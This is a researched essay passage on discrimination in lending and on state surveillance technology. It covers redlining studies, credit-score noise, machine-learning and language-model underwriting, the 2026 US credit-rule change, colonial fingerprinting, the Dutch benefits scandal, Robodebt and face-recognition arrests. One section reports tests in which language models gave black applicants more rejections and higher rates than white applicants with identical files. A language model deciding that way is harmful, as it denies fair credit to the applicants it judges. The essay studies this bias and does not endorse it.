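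They found that the lower-graded side later had lower home ownership, house values and rents. The gap in the black share of residents between D areas and neighbouring C areas also grew until about 1970 or 1980, then began to shrink. The maps could account for 15 to 30 per cent of the gaps between D and C areas in home ownership and the black share of residents from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 per cent of the gap in house values. The maps could also account for about half of the gaps in home ownership and house values between C and B areas. Hardly any black people lived in C or B areas when the agents drew the maps, so a low grade seems to have harmed white neighbourhoods as well.

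The HOLC mapped only cities with more than 40,000 residents, so researchers can compare mapped cities with unmapped ones instead of relying on borders. Hynsjö and Perdoni (2022), in *The Effects of Federal "Redlining" Maps*, trained a machine-learning program on census data and the real maps to grade neighbourhoods much as the HOLC's agents had. The program matched the real grade for more than 90 per cent of the neighbourhoods held back for testing. They then used it to draw maps for smaller, unmapped cities, and compared neighbourhoods the HOLC had graded D with those the program graded D.

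By 1940, property values and home ownership in D areas of the mapped cities had fallen substantially relative to their unmapped counterparts, and the black share of residents had risen. Property values in C areas had fallen too. The effects on prices lasted until the early 1980s. Aaronson and colleagues also compared whole cities just above and just below the population cutoff. They found broadly similar effects, but none when they repeated the comparison at an arbitrary cutoff of 25,000 residents.

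This design avoids the problem of neighbours who already differed. It assumes that cities on either side of the cutoff were otherwise alike, including in how the Federal Housing Administration treated them, and nobody has found evidence that they weren't. The results apply best to small cities, not to Chicago or Detroit. The maps' effect on prices by 1940 is also a little surprising, because the HOLC finished drawing them that year.

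### The case against the maps

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) destroyed its records of where it had insured loans. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, recovered the locations from county archives for Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. They traced every loan the HOLC made in these places and every loan the FHA insured there between 1935 and 1940, more than 16,000 in total.

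The Federal Housing Administration insured few loans in the poor urban neighbourhoods where most black borrowers lived. It had avoided them from its first years, before the HOLC made its maps, and its practices barely changed afterwards. One exception was a well-off Baltimore neighbourhood that developers had built for black owners, with covenants that barred white residents. The agency was apparently willing to insure black borrowers as long as they lived apart from white people. Its own underwriting manual advised against insuring loans in racially mixed areas, and by the end of 1935 the agency had its own block-by-block data on more than 150 cities. The HOLC gave it three or four copies of the finished maps sometime between 1937 and 1940.

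This is strong evidence that, in at least three cities, the most important federal lending programme did not need the HOLC maps to discriminate. It is weaker evidence about private lenders. Fishback and colleagues see almost no sign that private lenders had access to the maps, which the HOLC tried to keep confidential. But local lenders had helped to make the maps. Eight of the 14 people who reviewed the Cleveland map worked for lending institutions or as appraisers. The HOLC's parent body also explained this method of appraising neighbourhoods in a journal with a circulation of 6,000, so a banker could have learned it without seeing a map.

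Other researchers have asked how much the maps simply recorded existing differences between neighbourhoods. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues used the 1930 census, taken at least five years before the first map, to compare the two sides of future borders between C and D zones. They found that house prices were already 9 per cent lower on the D side, and the black share of residents was 5 percentage points higher. They also estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps, with agents bending borders to include black households, could explain at most 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of those households in D zones. Most black families lived deep inside areas of crowded, cheap and decaying houses that met the HOLC's criteria for high risk anyway.

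Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, ran a similar check using block-level data from Birmingham, Alabama. In both 1940 and 2010, households on lower-graded blocks were less likely to own their homes than households a couple of blocks away with a higher grade. Cragun and Barnett concluded that comparisons across borders severely overstate the effect of the maps. This objection is decisive against a study that only compares areas across borders today. It is weaker against Aaronson and colleagues, who had found the earlier differences themselves and tried to remove them. It also assumes that the maps could not have had any effect by 1940, but on Hynsjö and Perdoni's evidence, prices and ownership had already changed by then.

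The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if the maps were one product of a wider practice. The Federal Housing Administration also used a four-grade map, and both agencies had taken their ideas about race and property from estate agents. A 1924 code of ethics barred estate agents from bringing people of any race into a neighbourhood if their presence would lower property values there. Grading neighbourhoods partly by race probably reduced credit and investment for decades. It is uncertain how much of this damage came from the HOLC's own maps, but Jackson very likely overstates their share.

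Both sides accept that racism ran through the housing market and both agencies, that the Federal Housing Administration withheld insurance from neighbourhoods where most black people lived, and that the HOLC gave nearly all black neighbourhoods its lowest grade. They also agree that those neighbourhoods were already poorer when the agents arrived. Earlier discrimination in jobs, schools and housing had made them poorer, so an appraiser could accurately call them risky. Lenders who acted on that judgement helped keep the neighbourhoods risky, which is the feedback that Young described in the flight to the suburbs.

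Even on the higher estimates, the maps did not lock in racial gaps permanently, since their measured effects faded after about 1970. Congress banned racial criteria in housing finance in 1968 and passed laws in the 1970s that required lenders to disclose their mortgages and serve their whole area. Aaronson and colleagues think these laws may have helped but do not claim to have shown it. The national gap in home ownership has outlasted the effects on neighbourhoods, so the maps are unlikely to be its main cause today. However, families who missed decades of rising house prices had less to leave to their children.

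### From the loan officer to the credit score

For most of the twentieth century, loan officers judged an applicant's risk from an interview, a few documents and an impression of their character. An officer could make allowances for a temporary illness, but could also reject someone out of dislike. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied applications from 1990, when people still made most of these decisions. Lenders turned down 28 per cent of black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent of white ones. After the researchers controlled for income, debts, credit history and the property, a gap of about 8 percentage points remained. Critics questioned the quality of the data, but differences in risk could not easily explain the whole gap.

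Credit scoring replaced part of this judgement with a calculation. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to predict repayment from past records. In 1989 that company, now called FICO, introduced a score that any lender could use. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, began to encourage its use and built software that recommended which loans to accept. A typical score combines information from a person's credit file, such as missed payments, current debts and the age of the accounts. Lenders use it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for whether the person will repay the next loan.

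American law bars lenders from using race in a credit-scoring formula. The formula gives identical credit files the same score, while a loan officer might treat them differently. But two people who are equally likely to repay may have different files, and one file may contain less useful information than the other.

### Scores that carry less information

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, asked how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default for different groups. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to property records and to a marketing database with data on income and ethnicity. The main difficulty was that nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so they looked at how rejected mortgage applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans, which predicted mortgage default well.

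The credit score was 7 to 9 per cent less accurate for minority and low-income applicants than for others. Accuracy here means how reliably the score ranked people who later defaulted as riskier than people who did not. The score was noisier for these applicants, which means that it was more often wrong in both directions, not necessarily that it was too low overall.

Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave minority borrowers more weight and tried advanced machine learning, but the difference in accuracy between groups hardly changed. About half of that difference came from the information in borrowers' credit files. Some files were thin, with few loans or only a few years of history, and others showed only one type of loan or a past default. Much of the rest seems to reflect defaults that are inherently harder to predict, for example because the borrower's income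 is more exposed to recessions.

To find out how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender deciding whether to approve a mortgage based on a credit score and some other information. They estimated that the typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, and that making the score equally precise for both groups would have cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals would have gone to applicants the lender should have approved by its own commercial standards. The approval estimates assume, among other things, that errors and risks are normally distributed and that nothing else in the market changes.

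A person who can't get a loan also can't build the credit record that would make their next score more precise, so the imprecision persists. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", and it can happen without prejudice at any stage.

### How noise alone changes approval rates

An invented example shows how a difference in precision produces a difference in approvals. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally reliable. In each group, true quality *q* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The lender sees only a signal *s*, which equals *q* plus random noise with mean 0 and variance *v*, and approves anyone whose estimated quality is above 0.5.

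A sensible lender doesn't take the signal at face value. If the signal is noisy, a high reading is partly luck, so the best estimate lies closer to the group's average:

*estimated quality = s / (1 + v)*

For group A the noise variance is 0.25, so the lender multiplies the signal by 0.8. For group B the variance is 1, so it multiplies the signal by 0.5. A group A applicant with a signal of 0.8 has an estimated quality of 0.64 and passes. A group B applicant with the same signal has an estimated quality of 0.40, and the lender rejects the application.

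Within each group, the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 + *v*), which is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The bar of 0.5 is therefore 0.56 standard deviations above the mean in group A and 0.71 in group B. About 29 per cent of group A pass, compared with 24 per cent of group B, although the groups are equally reliable and the lender has no preference between them.

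The result reverses if the bar is below the average. A lender that accepts an estimated quality of −0.5 or higher will approve about 71 per cent of group A and 76 per cent of group B. Noise pulls everyone's estimate towards the average, which helps a group when the average is above the bar.

| Noise variance | Approved with the bar at 0.5 | Approved with the bar at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect information) | 31% | 69% |
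| 0.25 (group A) | 29% | 71% |
| 1 (group B) | 24% | 76% |

Approval rates also don't show that the noise mostly hurts reliable people in group B, whom the lender can't tell apart from the rest. With the approval bar at 0.5, a strong applicant with a true quality of 1 has a 77 per cent chance of approval in group A but only a 50 per cent chance in group B. A weak applicant with a true quality of 0 has an 11 per cent chance in group A and a 16 per cent chance in group B.

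Whether a real lender's cutoff is above or below the average is an empirical question. Blattner and Nelson estimate that more precise scores raised approvals for minority applicants for American mortgages, so the greater noise in their scores did hold them back.

### Are the scores too low?

The best recent data suggest that, on average, credit scores do not underrate black borrowers, although many critics assume they do. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. The average score in 2020 was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for black people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of black people fell seriously behind on a debt in the following four years, compared with 47 per cent of white people, so the score had understated the difference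 in risk between the two groups.

Blattner and Nelson found no such pattern in their later work on mortgage applicants, who are a more select group than the general population. Both findings are compatible with noisy scores, which can be too high for a group on average and still too low for its most reliable members.

The gap in scores opens early, mainly because of missed payments. By age 30, 73 per cent of black people had a serious delinquency on their record, against 36 per cent of white people. Unpaid phone, television and utility bills were the most common source, followed by medical bills. Loan defaults made up less than half. Income and wealth explained at most 10 to 35 per cent of the gaps in repayment between groups. Bakker and colleagues compared children who had moved at different ages and estimated that where people grew up accounts for more than half of the differences in repayment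 between places. They can't yet explain how, but suggest that children pick up local habits and that friendships with better-off families may matter.

On this evidence, an accurate credit score can perpetuate an old inequality. Lenders who rely on the score will keep charging some people more, or rejecting them, partly because of where they grew up. If lenders instead raised every black applicant's score, they would make more loans, but more borrowers would default, which would hurt those borrowers too. The gap in scores is a structural inequity in either case, and changing the formula will do little to close it.

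### Machine learning and automated lenders

Lenders have since moved from simple formulas to machine learning, which finds complicated patterns in borrowers' data. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther predicted default on American mortgages with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning. The machine learning model was more accurate overall, but black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to have their estimated risk go down. In a simulated market, the new model widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

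This could happen in two ways. A flexible model may infer a borrower's race from other facts in the file and use it. Or it may learn more about how risks combine, for instance that a small deposit is much riskier when the borrower has a low income. Fuster and his co-authors attributed most of the change to the second, so removing every trace of race from the data would leave most of the effect in place.

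Automated lending systems do poorly compared with an ideal lender, but they compare more favourably with human lenders. When Freddie Mac's software was new, Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn (2002) found that it predicted default better than human underwriters and would have approved more applicants from underserved groups. Freddie Mac had an interest in that result, but independent researchers have since found similar results.

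Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace examined interest rates on mortgages where Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government carried the risk of default. Lenders therefore had little reason to charge different rates to borrowers with the same measured risk. In a 2019 draft of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, they reported that black and Hispanic borrowers paid more, but the extra charge was about 40 per cent smaller at lenders that took applications entirely online. But in the version published in 2022, online lenders' disparities were similar to other lenders' on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, and smaller only on some of the loans that the Federal Housing Administration insured. An algorithm can also discriminate on price without data on anyone's race, by charging more to people who are unlikely to shop around.

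*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, by Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo (2022), uses the underwriting software's recommendation on each application, which earlier researchers lacked. Minority applicants were less likely to get a favourable recommendation, mostly because they had lower credit scores and larger debts. After accounting for these differences, lenders rejected minority applicants only 1 to 2 percentage points more often than white applicants, and some of that gap reflected risks that appear in the application file but not in the data. The gap in Boston a generation earlier was 8 points, but the periods, places and data differ, so the whole difference can't be attributed to automation. The study also leaves out people whom lenders discouraged from applying.

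Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, could bring back something closer to a loan officer's overall judgement, since they can assess a whole file. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues gave several models real loan applications with an invented race and credit score added. The models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for black applicants than for white applicants with the same file. A black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval, and the gap was widest for the riskier loans. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

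In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), Israel Abebe Azime and colleagues tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They found that how an applicant's details were laid out as text affected both the accuracy of the decisions and the differences between groups. Some formats that made the models more accurate also made them less fair.

These were tests, not records of real lending, and developers have since replaced the models with much more capable ones. Bowen's team stated the applicant's race, which a lender would not do, though a name or address can reveal it. Still, one added sentence can remove the disparity and a change of layout can bring it back, so a lender has good reason to test the exact system it intends to use.

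### The end of disparate impact under the credit law

Until this year such testing had a clear legal purpose in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lending discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. From 1977 Regulation B, which implements the act, included an "effects test" for what lawyers call disparate impact. A lender could break the law unintentionally if its practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice had a legitimate justification and no less discriminatory alternative could achieve the same purpose. For example, a bank that refuses all mortgages below $100,000 may never consider race, but it will turn away more black applicants if they tend to buy cheaper homes.

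The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the effects test in a rule it issued on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21. A lender now breaks the federal credit law only by discriminating on purpose, which still includes deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit act. It points out that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims only under particular laws, and has looked for wording about the effects of a practice. The agency finds no such wording in the credit act. The old test relied on congressional committee reports that endorsed it, but the agency considers the text clear enough to make them unnecessary. It also cites an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump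 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments and said most of the commenters opposed the change. Industry groups and some policy groups supported it. Lenders have long worried that the only safe defence against a statistical claim is to adjust decisions by race, which is itself illegal.

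Four organisations sued on May 27, arguing in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the credit act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, the same words the Supreme Court used when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. Congress also considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination, and passed neither. The organisations add that the agency allowed only 32 days for comments, over the Thanksgiving holiday, and offered speculation instead of evidence about the benefits of the change.

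The plaintiffs argue that automated models now decide who sees an offer, who gets a loan and at what price. They say a modeller who trains such a system on past lending can unintentionally "bake in" past discrimination, and a test for intent will not catch it. Two of the plaintiffs sell fair-lending analysis to banks and say they have lost work because of the rule, so they also have a commercial interest. But the argument fits the evidence on credit scores well. A thin credit file is a less accurate guide to a borrower's reliability, though nobody designed it to be. Lenders can therefore reject reliable people without intending to discriminate, and a regulator that can look only for intent will find nothing wrong.

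The rule makes two other changes. It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which Rouzer says had stopped lenders from choosing to keep their branches and advertising out of black communities. It also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which had let for-profit lenders offer loans designed for groups that had been short of credit. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit over all three changes.

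Disparate impact still applies to mortgages, because the Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but that act doesn't cover car loans, credit cards or most lending to small businesses. Some states have their own rules. New Jersey adopted one, and in September the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

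The plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the court to suspend the federal rule while the case is pending, and both sides have until January 12, 2027 to finish their written arguments. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on financial law, expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the agency. In the meantime, if a lender's car-loan model rejects reliable black applicants more often than reliable white ones, the federal credit act does not require the lender to look for a better model, as long as it did not intend to discriminate.

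## How have states and companies used technology to control people?

A lender that misjudges someone can refuse them a loan, but a government can tax people, tell them where to live, stop their income or lock them up. Officials need to identify people to do any of this reliably, and for centuries they relied on names, signatures and witnesses. British officials in nineteenth-century India distrusted all of these, and some began using handprints and fingerprints instead.

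### Fingerprints in colonial India

In 1858 William Herschel, a magistrate in Bengal, asked a local businessman to put an inked handprint on a contract to supply road stone, so that he couldn't later deny the agreement. From 1877 Herschel took fingerprints from pensioners and from people registering deeds in the Hooghly district, but the practice lapsed when he left. *Forensic Science and Scientific Measures of Criminal Identification in British India* (Basu, 2019) describes a Calcutta police bureau of 1892 that instead identified repeat offenders by measuring their heads, arms and feet. The world's first fingerprint bureau opened in the same building in 1897.

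The new bureau depended on a filing system. Anyone with a little training can compare two prints, but when a prisoner gives a false name, a police force with tens of thousands of cards needs another way to find the right one. The clerks first noted which of the prisoner's ten fingers had a whorl, a pattern of rings or spirals. Since each finger either has a whorl or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. The clerks kept each combination in its own pigeonhole, so they could search one pigeonhole instead of the whole collection. Officials could now identify someone without relying on what anyone told them.

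Edward Henry, who ran the Bengal police and later London's, listed the uses of fingerprinting in his handbook *Classification and Uses of Finger Prints* (1913). In England, the register covered convicted criminals and expelled foreigners. In India, the government also took prints from pensioners, postal workers, examination candidates and pilgrims going to Mecca, and employers took them from labourers who signed contracts or received advances. When the Survey of India dismissed a man for misbehaviour, it sent a copy of his thumbprint to all its working parties so that he could not return under another name. By 1905, officials in the Transvaal, in South Africa, held about 50,000 sets of prints from Chinese labourers and used them to catch deserters.

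Some Indians gained from this. A poppy grower could show that a middleman had forged his receipt, and Henry wrote that growers appreciated the protection, though he was promoting the system. But employers could use the register to check a labourer's past, while labourers had no register of employers who cheated. The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 also put whole communities of supposed criminals under surveillance, and a 1911 version let magistrates order fingerprints from any registered member at any time. India did not repeal the Criminal Tribes Act until 1952 (Gandee, 2018).

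Historians disagree about who invented the fingerprint filing system named after Henry. Basu credits Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, two Indian officers who worked under Henry. Chandak Sengoopta, in *Imprint of the Raj*, finds weaknesses on both sides and leaves the question open. He traces fingerprinting to British distrust of Indians after the rebellion of 1857. The historian David Arnold, in *A handy detection method at tips of imperial fingers* (Times Higher Education, 2004), found this persuasive but regretted that the book had no footnotes.

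Historians also disagree about how new this kind of government was. Breckenridge (2011), in *Global genealogies of the biometric state (part 1)*, argues that fingerprinting broke with paper-based government and was meant from the start for imperial subjects who couldn't read. Simon Cole had earlier described it as a link between a body and a paper record. Henry's examples fit Cole's account better, since most of the thumbprints went onto deeds, receipts and contracts. Breckenridge's main evidence comes from South Africa.

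### South Africa's pass system

Slaves in the Cape had to carry passes as early as 1760. By the mid-twentieth century, black South Africans had to deal with 28 documents and forms, many of them easy to forge. In 1952 Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister who designed much of apartheid, replaced them with a single reference book linked to a central register of fingerprints in Pretoria. Africans called it the *dompas*, the stupid pass.

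*From Hubris to Chaos* (Breckenridge, 2002) describes how the book helped officials. A policeman could look through one book instead of questioning someone about a bundle of papers. Workers had to pay their tax arrears before they could register, which brought in some £300,000 more in the districts concerned between March and October 1953 than the year before. The book had no room for a written employment contract. An official in Durban, who was handling 200 to 300 complaints a month from black workers about broken contracts, objected that workers needed one for protection, but the government in Pretoria overruled him.

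The register itself soon failed. Its chief clerk calculated that nobody could reliably process more than 30 sets of fingerprints a day, and the government planned to register about five million adults. By mid-1954 about 80,000 cards were arriving every month and the backlog was growing. People learned to forge the new books too, and the police eventually stopped sending enquiries to the bureau. But an officer in the street could arrest anyone whose book was missing or lacked the right stamp without consulting the bureau.

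In *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population*, Savage (1984) counted 17.25 million prosecutions under the pass laws between 1916 and 1982. They peaked at 693,661 in 1967/8, or about 1,900 a day. Savage treated the figures only as orders of magnitude, partly because officials had agreed in 1974 to "colour" some of them.

Computers do not explain the peak in prosecutions. The bureau began moving its records onto magnetic tape in 1966 and took more than five years to finish, while prosecutions fell to about 171,000 by 1980/81. This fall doesn't show that control had loosened, because officials could use other laws. In 1981 they deported 3,666 people from Cape Town as foreigners, after South Africa had declared the independence of the Transkei, one of the territories it set aside for black people.

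A separate register covered everyone else, and IBM built the database for its later version, known as the Book of Life. Foreign campaigners against apartheid argued in *Automating Apartheid* (1982) that American computers were helping to run the system. Historians have since found that the state was less efficient than this suggests. Breckenridge's *The Book of Life* (2014) found that identity cards issued in the 1950s and early 1960s had been surprisingly successful at assigning a race to six million people, whereas the computerised version failed even to register the same people again. The racial categories outlasted both, according to an appeal for surviving copies on the website SLiPnet. The register mattered mostly as a way of classifying people, which it could do even if it was nearly useless for finding them. Its errors did the government little harm, because anyone the police stopped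 had to prove that their papers were in order.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Two recent welfare systems put claimants in a similar position. The Dutch tax office pays working parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang defrauded the benefits system, politicians demanded stricter checks. The tax office began using a risk model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored each application from 0 to 1, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand.

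One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that reviewing officials could not see why an application had scored highly, so they began each review suspicious without knowing why.

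Officials and the law were responsible for everything that followed. The tax office stopped payments and demanded proof, sometimes going back years. Parents who had paid slightly too little of their own share, or could not document it, had to return the entire year's benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 and was €200 short on her own share could owe the full €12,000. Officials also refused a payment plan to parents they thought had acted with intent or gross negligence.

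The model did not flag all the victims either. In the case that exposed the scandal, a fraud team stopped benefits to about 300 families in 2014 because it suspected their childminding agency. The rule that families had to repay everything came from the tax office's interpretation of a 2005 law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had always allowed the office to demand less.

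A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed, and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Statistics Netherlands found that people with a migration background, single parents and people on low incomes were heavily over-represented among the victims. It is unclear how many of the victims the model had picked. A better model would have picked different parents to investigate, but the same ruinous rule would have applied to them.

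### Robodebt

Australia's scheme, which the public called Robodebt, used no machine learning. People on benefits there report their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office holds a figure for the year. Officials had long compared the two, and when the figures didn't match, they contacted employers to find out what the person had earned and when. From 2016 the government automated the comparison, dropped most of these enquiries and went from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

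Where a person did not supply better information, the program divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights. The average was a proxy for what the person had earned in each one, and a poor proxy for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job and lived on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She reported everything correctly. The program would spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and conclude that she had been earning A$1,000 in each, including those on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, it would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight:

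*false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525*

She then had to disprove the debt with payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. If she missed the letter or could not find the records, the debt stood, often with a 10 per cent penalty, and the government could send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method in several cases in 2017. The government did not appeal, so no higher court examined the method and the rulings stayed out of public view. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, was invalid. The court later said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people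 and collected A$751 million. The government repaid the money, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. It also found that officials had misled the cabinet about whether the scheme needed a new law. In McKeown's terms, the injustice was avoidable from the beginning, because people in government knew of the problem and could have stopped it. Officials had made averaging errors before, but the software, which did a simple division, made thousands of them a week.

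### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

Police use face recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database, often of driving licence or police photographs. The software lists the people who look most like the suspect, but the suspect may not be in the database. Larger databases contain more lookalikes. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search of ten million faces will on average match ten innocent people.

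By about April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 14 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match, according to *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by its staff members Yu and Wessler. The fourteenth, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. At least one more case has since come to light, that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested for cheque fraud. In November a federal judge in Kentucky allowed him to sue the detective who had him arrested, ruling that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). A Jacksonville father is probably the sixteenth case (Payne, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, 2026).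 Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon as the fifteenth, but he was already among the ACLU's 14.

The true number is probably higher. Police do not always tell courts or defendants that they used the software, and someone who pleads guilty or can't afford a lawyer may never find out. But nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person, so the count cannot show how often the technology fails. Nor does anyone know whether police would have made fewer mistakes relying on witnesses alone.

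Most of the people on the list are black. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced far more false matches for black and Asian faces than for white ones, though some of the most accurate showed little difference. Newer software may well have narrowed the gap. The list's racial makeup could also have other causes, including whose photographs the police hold and which crimes they investigate.

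In several wrongful arrests, police conduct mattered at least as much as the facial recognition software. Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man they wanted. In at least seven cases, police put the person the software suggested into a photo line-up. Witnesses then chose the person who looked most like the culprit. The software had chosen him for the same reason, so their choice added little evidence. Detroit no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a software match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law.

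### Who owns the AI that other people depend on?

Governments wrote or commissioned the Dutch and Australian systems and could shut them down, but a few companies own much of today's AI. Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, argue in *Artificial Power* (June 2025) that this ownership gives those companies power over everyone else.

They argue that the largest companies have three advantages. Few others can afford the chips and data centres needed to train and run the largest models. Companies with billions of users also hold data that a newcomer can't easily get, and they can put AI systems into the phones, search engines and office software that people already use. A new developer therefore has to rent computing from a larger company, take its investment or reach customers through its products, so the largest companies profit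 whichever developer does best. They add that most other people encounter AI when an employer, landlord or public agency uses it on them. Uber's drivers, for example, had no say in the software that set their pay.

Good evidence supports the claims about computing and distribution. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic on terms that had the AI companies spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In 2025 the court extended its limits on exclusive deals to Google's AI app because it saw the same risk there.

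The conclusion about power over everyone else needs more support. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew from small organisations into rivals of their investors, and several Chinese developers let anyone download and run models that are close to the best. Robodebt also shows that an institution can dominate people with very little computing if the law lets it take their money before hearing their objections. Concentrated ownership matters most where customers can't leave. A hospital or city council that has built its work around one company's model may have to accept higher prices or new terms, and some researchers fear more drastic consequences if a few companies control far more capable systems.

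### Is it colonialism?

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies are taking over human life by turning it into data, much as European empires seized land and labour. They call this "data colonialism". They say that both the empires and the companies treat what they take as a free natural resource, set the terms themselves and describe the result as progress. They also argue that colonial plunder helped to pay for industrial capitalism, and they expect data to support a new economic order in the same way. They don't claim that data colonialism is as violent as the earlier kind.

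Many readers think the comparison with colonialism goes too far. Colonial powers killed and enslaved people and drove them off their land, while most people who use a search engine can stop. When a company copies people's data, they also keep whatever the data described, unlike farmers whose fields are taken. Stefano Calzati, in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* (2021), also objected that the theory is too general and pays too little attention to which states and companies have power over whom.

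The comparison with colonialism works better for particular institutions than for data in general. A teenager in London who gives an app her location has a different kind of problem from someone listed in a biometric register. Breckenridge points out that the most powerful fingerprint and iris registers are being built in former colonies, where privacy law is weak and many people lack papers. European passports store biometric data too, but governments deliberately limited what officials can do with it. Yet the same governments take all ten fingerprints from many migrants. Those registers descend directly from Henry's fingerprint filing system.

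### When technology spread money and power

M-Pesa, a service that lets people in Kenya send money by text message, is the most famous counter-example. Safaricom launched it in 2007, and it reached millions of people whom banks had ignored. Users deposit and withdraw cash at small shops that act as agents. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared households that had gained many nearby agents between 2008 and 2010 with households that had gained few. By 2014, those that had gained many were spending more. Suri and Jack estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 per cent of Kenyan households, out of poverty and had helped 185,000 women move from subsistence farming into business.

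Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere disputed this in 2019. They argued that Suri and Jack had left out small businesses that failed or took customers from others, debts from mobile lending, and profits that went to Safaricom's foreign shareholders. Agents may also have opened where trade was already growing, which would exaggerate the benefit.

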